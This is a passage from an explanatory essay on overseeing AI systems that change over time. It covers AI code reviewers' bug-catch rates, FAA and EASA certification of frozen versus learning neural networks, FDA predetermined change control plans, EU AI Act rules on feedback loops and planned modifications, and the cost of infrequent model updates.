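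The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the code was merged. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs people found only afterwards. The second figure is more striking because those bugs had already got past any earlier review.

Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and human reviewers catch 60 before merging and miss 40. At these rates, the AI would catch about 48 of the 60 and 26 of the 40:

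| Who reviews the code | Bugs caught | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 60 | 40 |
| AI only | 74 | 26 |
| Both | 86 | 14 |

In this example, AI does better than people, but the two together do much better than either alone. Replacing the human reviewers with AI would let through 12 bugs they used to catch. The 60/40 split is invented, and the real numbers also include undiscovered bugs, which no such test can count.

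Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, where more of the bugs could be recognised only with knowledge of the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers do worse on larger pull requests, which is a concern because the pull requests in the other study nearly doubled in size. The reviewers seldom ran the code they were judging, and some relied on misleading descriptions or comments. If the same model writes the code and its description, it may make the same mistake in both. The test provides little evidence about this risk because its examples go back to 2015, long before AI wrote much code.

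AI reviewers are improving quickly. Between February and July 2026, the best overall result on the open-source bugs rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. But giving people an AI's review does not necessarily help them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who started from an AI's review found more low-severity problems, but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. For example, a company could have people review changes to payments and passwords, and let AI handle small changes to a help page. This is a sensible use of limited time, though a small change can have large effects, as Knight's missing counter showed.

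Companies can also limit the damage from a bug that every reviewer misses by releasing a change to a few users first and having a program restore the old version if errors increase. Knight installed its new code in stages, but finished before any customer order could use it, so the stages tested very little. When its technicians restored the old version, they spread the fault to seven more servers. Restoring an old version automatically is a good safeguard only if somebody has recently tested that version too.

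## Rules for systems that keep learning

Knight Capital could install new trading software without a regulator's approval, but the maker of an aircraft or a medical device usually has to show that the product is safe before selling it, and again after an important change. This process is hard to apply to a network that changes its own weights, because the network may differ from the approved version within a day. Aviation regulators in the US and Europe have so far concentrated on networks whose weights stay fixed in use. US medical regulators and the European Union's AI Act allow some changes without a new approval, provided the maker described them beforehand.

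### Learned and learning AI

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the US. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is static once it is in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. According to a footnote, a learned algorithm is "under the direct control of the designer", while a learning one adapts to its surroundings.

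Even a neural network that has stopped learning is hard to certify. Aviation engineers start with a requirement for the whole aircraft, derive narrower requirements for each system and part, and trace every piece of the design back to them. For example, a requirement to warn the pilot about low fuel leads to a threshold on a gauge and then to a few lines of code. Nobody can trace a network's thousands of weights back to requirements. Some standard checks also lose their meaning. Software testers normally check that their tests have run every part of the code, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can do this for a neural network, since every input passes through all the units.

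The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require a system to do its job and keep the effects of failures acceptable, whatever the technology. It lacks agreed methods for showing that learned AI meets these requirements. The designer has to consider the full range of conditions the network will meet during its lifetime, provide the evidence before the network goes into service, and monitor it afterwards. A company may record data in flight and retrain the network on the ground, but every new version needs its own safety evidence. The FAA accepts that this limits how often companies can update their networks.

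The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of an AI that keeps learning. Either the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself, or the safeguards would have to be in the AI's surroundings. The FAA is concerned that a system may adapt in a way that makes it worse, or learn something inaccurate or true only in unusual circumstances. NASA's F-15 had shown that this can happen even when the weights stay within their limits. The FAA's roadmap suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

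In 2024 the FAA called work on systems that keep learning a lower priority and expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly safety-critical learned AI, which stops learning before it is deployed, might be possible in three to five years.

### Why flying hours are not enough

A learning network might seem able to earn approval through a long record of safe flights. The difficulty is the amount of flying required. Guidance for airliners allows a "major" failure, one that significantly reduces safety margins, about once in 100,000 flight hours. To show this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to fly without a single such failure for

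−ln(0.05) / 0.00001 ≈ 300,000 hours

A hundred aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need 300 days to log 300,000 hours. If the network changes on day 200, most of those hours will have tested the earlier version. For catastrophic failures, which the guidance allows about once in a billion hours, the same calculation gives 3 billion hours. Engineers therefore depend heavily on evidence about the design, so it matters that a network's design can't be traced.

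Runtime assurance, the approach behind the X-62A's safety filter, offers a way around the problem. The FAA plans to study it, and asks why the backup should not be the main system if it can guarantee safety. The X-62A suggests that a safe backup may not be able to do the main system's job. Its backup could fly a safe level turn, but that alone would not get an aircraft to its destination. The FAA's other questions are harder, including how confident it can be in the backup's guarantee. It raises them for learned AI, but because such filters don't depend on the weights, runtime assurance is also the most plausible way to eventually certify AI that keeps learning.

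For now, the FAA is gaining experience with much simpler systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a calculation that takes a lot of computing power, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins and the FAA agreed on the evidence needed to show that the network meets the regulations, including the conditions it is meant for, the origin of its training data and its test results.

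### Europe's position on online learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has reached a similar result through a different approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that Europe starts with standards, while the US starts with applications.

Aviation rules grade each part of a system from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In the second version of its guidance, from 2024, EASA said it would initially accept no networks at levels A or B, because experience was limited and some necessary methods did not exist yet. It would accept networks trained on examples without correct answers only at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the guidance confines training to the ground, separate from the network's use in the air. The maker must analyse which evidence still applies even when moving an unchanged network to different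 hardware.

EASA has since published two proposals. The first, from November 2025, responds to the AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The second, from June 2026, is a new version of the guidance. EASA (2026) announced that this version adds reinforcement learning and covers highly automated systems whose human operator may be far away or absent.

A regulator can add reinforcement learning to its rules without allowing online learning, because an agent can practise in a simulator, as the X-62A's did, and then fly with frozen weights. Neither the announcement nor EASA's account to Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026 mentions approving networks that learn in service. In the September paper, EASA does ask how operators will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. Operators would then have to correct the problem through an update.

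SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the committee's draft standard, describes a first edition limited to supervised learning on the ground and to level C at most, with online learning excluded to limit risk. It treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A model that has changed since it passed its tests would not fit this scheme.

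Progress has been slow even with these restrictions. A first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. After seven years of work, the industry still has no finished standard for frozen networks, so one for networks that learn in flight is probably a long way off.

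### Changes approved in advance

Medical software has stronger reasons to change, because hospitals buy new scanners and treat new kinds of patient. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
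- a protocol that sets out how the maker will develop and test each change, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

Under the plan, the maker can release a new version without another application only if it fits the description and passes the tests. A change that goes beyond the plan may need a new application, and the maker can't use the plan to change the device's purpose.

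One of the first devices with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It analyses ultrasound pictures of the heart as the user takes them and shows how to move the probe to get a better view. In a trial that Narang and colleagues published in 2021, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it on 240 patients. Cardiologists found 98.8% of the scans good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

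The FDA's regulation for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The maker has to state how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and specify the measurements and pass marks for smaller changes. The protocol is a release gate, but one that a regulator has examined before the maker uses it.

The pass mark needs care. Suppose a plan allows the maker to retrain such a network for a new ultrasound machine if nurses get usable pictures from at least 90% of 240 patients. A version whose true rate is only 88% still has about a 20% chance of passing, because the result depends on which patients happen to take part. If the maker tries six equally poor versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is

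1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

A maker that updates often will get more of these lucky passes. The plan can guard against them with a larger test, a higher pass mark or a limit on the number of attempts. If the maker reuses the same 240 patients, its engineers could also gradually fit the network to them.

### A medical device that adapts every day

The FDA's guidance allows a plan to include changes that software makes automatically, as well as changes that people make. In practice, regulators have mostly dealt with frozen networks. The FDA wrote in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI software it had authorised until then typically used "locked" algorithms, and this still seems to be usual for neural networks.

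Yet in May 2023 the FDA cleared a continuously adapting insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, the iLet Bionic Pancreas. The user enters only their body weight at the start. The software then adjusts the doses using readings from a glucose sensor and keeps adapting to that person's needs. It is an adaptive controller in the same broad sense as the X-15's MH-96, and engineers designed its algorithm for this one task.

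In a 13-week trial with 326 participants, published in 2022, a standard measure of long-term blood sugar fell on average from 7.9% to 7.3% with the pump and stayed at 7.7% with ordinary care. Severe episodes of low blood sugar were somewhat more frequent with the pump, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

No regulator could review every adjustment the device makes for each patient, but the FDA could still judge it because the adaptation has a narrow purpose, a sensor measures the result every few minutes, and a trial can test the whole process of adapting on many people. The FAA wants the same kind of evidence for learning AI, about how the system learns rather than about each version it produces. But a few hundred people represent future patients much better than a few hundred flights represent all the ways an aircraft can break.

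### The AI Act on feedback loops and planned changes

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, explicitly covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Two of its articles apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for deciding who gets a loan or a job.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. Developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

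Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%. Its model estimates that 80% of applicants from one district will repay, when the true figure is 95%. The bank refuses everyone from the district, so it never finds out that most of them would have repaid. The model can go on learning from the bank's other customers for years without correcting this mistake. One remedy is to lend to a small random sample of the people the bank would otherwise refuse. This costs the bank some money if the model was right, but it is the only way to learn from its own customers that the model was wrong.

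A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the requirements as it changes.

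This resembles the FDA's plan, but for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A bank could describe the changes it expects its lending model to make and then approve its own description. The Act requires the description to be detailed but sets no numerical limit on how much a system may change. If a provider wrote only that accuracy would stay between 85% and 95%, the system could become much worse for one group of customers while its average accuracy stayed within that range. Article 43(4) alone would not catch this, though the Act's other requirements, including those on data and human oversight, would still apply.

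These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the listed uses, such as lending and recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Nobody therefore has much experience of how Article 43(4) works in practice.

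Aviation is handled separately. EASA's 2025 proposal responds to the section of the Act that contains Article 15, which covers feedback loops. Article 43 is in a different section, and its exemption for planned changes does not automatically allow aircraft makers to let a network learn in flight.

### Does restricting learning count as control?

The rules differ most in how they treat weights that change during use:

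| | Change during use | New versions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, US and Europe | No agreed way to certify it | New safety evidence for each | The regulator |
| US medical devices | Possible if the FDA accepts the evidence | No new application for changes that fit the plan and pass its tests | The FDA approves the plan, and the maker runs the tests |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Allowed, with measures against feedback loops | No new assessment for changes described in advance | Often the provider |

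The FAA agrees with sceptics that nobody can inspect every version of a network that learns in use, and it considers such a network to be outside its designer's direct control. The industry standard excludes online learning. If engineers had a dependable way to control online learning, these organisations would have less reason to keep it out of aircraft.

But the rules also show what people can do about the problem. Aviation regulators accept that fast, unchecked change is hard to control, so they don't certify systems that change this way. This makes the second premise, that behaviour changes after release, largely false for certified aircraft. Refusing certification is an effective form of control, though it provides little evidence about whether anyone could control a network that did learn in flight. The FDA's plans go further. They set out which changes to a device are acceptable instead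 of predicting what it will become, and people can decide this in advance if they can measure the results.

A restriction also works only where somebody has the power to enforce it. An airline can't legally carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft. But programming assistants are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and Cursor doesn't need a regulator's approval for each new version of Composer. So some of the models that change most often are subject to the fewest of these rules. The harm from a programming assistant's faulty suggestion is, however, usually easier to undo than the harm from a plane crash.

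### The cost of waiting

Restrictions on learning have a cost when conditions change. Suppose a frozen model loses r percentage points of accuracy a month, its maker releases a new version every T months, and each version takes L months to prepare and approve after the last of its training data arrives. When a version comes out, its data are already L months old, and when the next one replaces it they are L + T months old. The average loss is therefore

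r × (L + T/2)

If r is 1 and the model is updated yearly, with six months to prepare and approve each update, it is on average 12 points worse than a model with current data. If a plan agreed in advance cuts the six months to two, the average loss falls to 8 points. With monthly updates and two weeks of preparation, it is 1 point. Such monthly updates provide most of the benefit of continued learning without letting the weights change in use. This weakens the argument that frozen systems are no safer because the world changes while they stay the same.

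The calculation assumes gradual change. A sudden change is worse because there may be no time for an update. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes software at the University of Michigan's hospital that warned staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When Covid-19 patients arrived in the spring of 2020, the link between fever and bacterial sepsis changed, and the software produced so many false alarms that the hospital switched it off. Online learning might have helped, but only after doctors had established which of the new patients had sepsis, because the software would have needed those diagnoses to learn from.

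Air behaves much as it did ten years ago, so a frozen network in an aircraft may lose little with age. Freezing it is a disadvantage mainly in rare emergencies, such as the broken control surface that NASA's F-15 was meant to survive, when the pilot can't wait for a certified update. Designers can train the network on many kinds of damage before freezing it, but if they left out the kind that occurs, the aircraft has to rely on its conventional controls and the pilot's skill.
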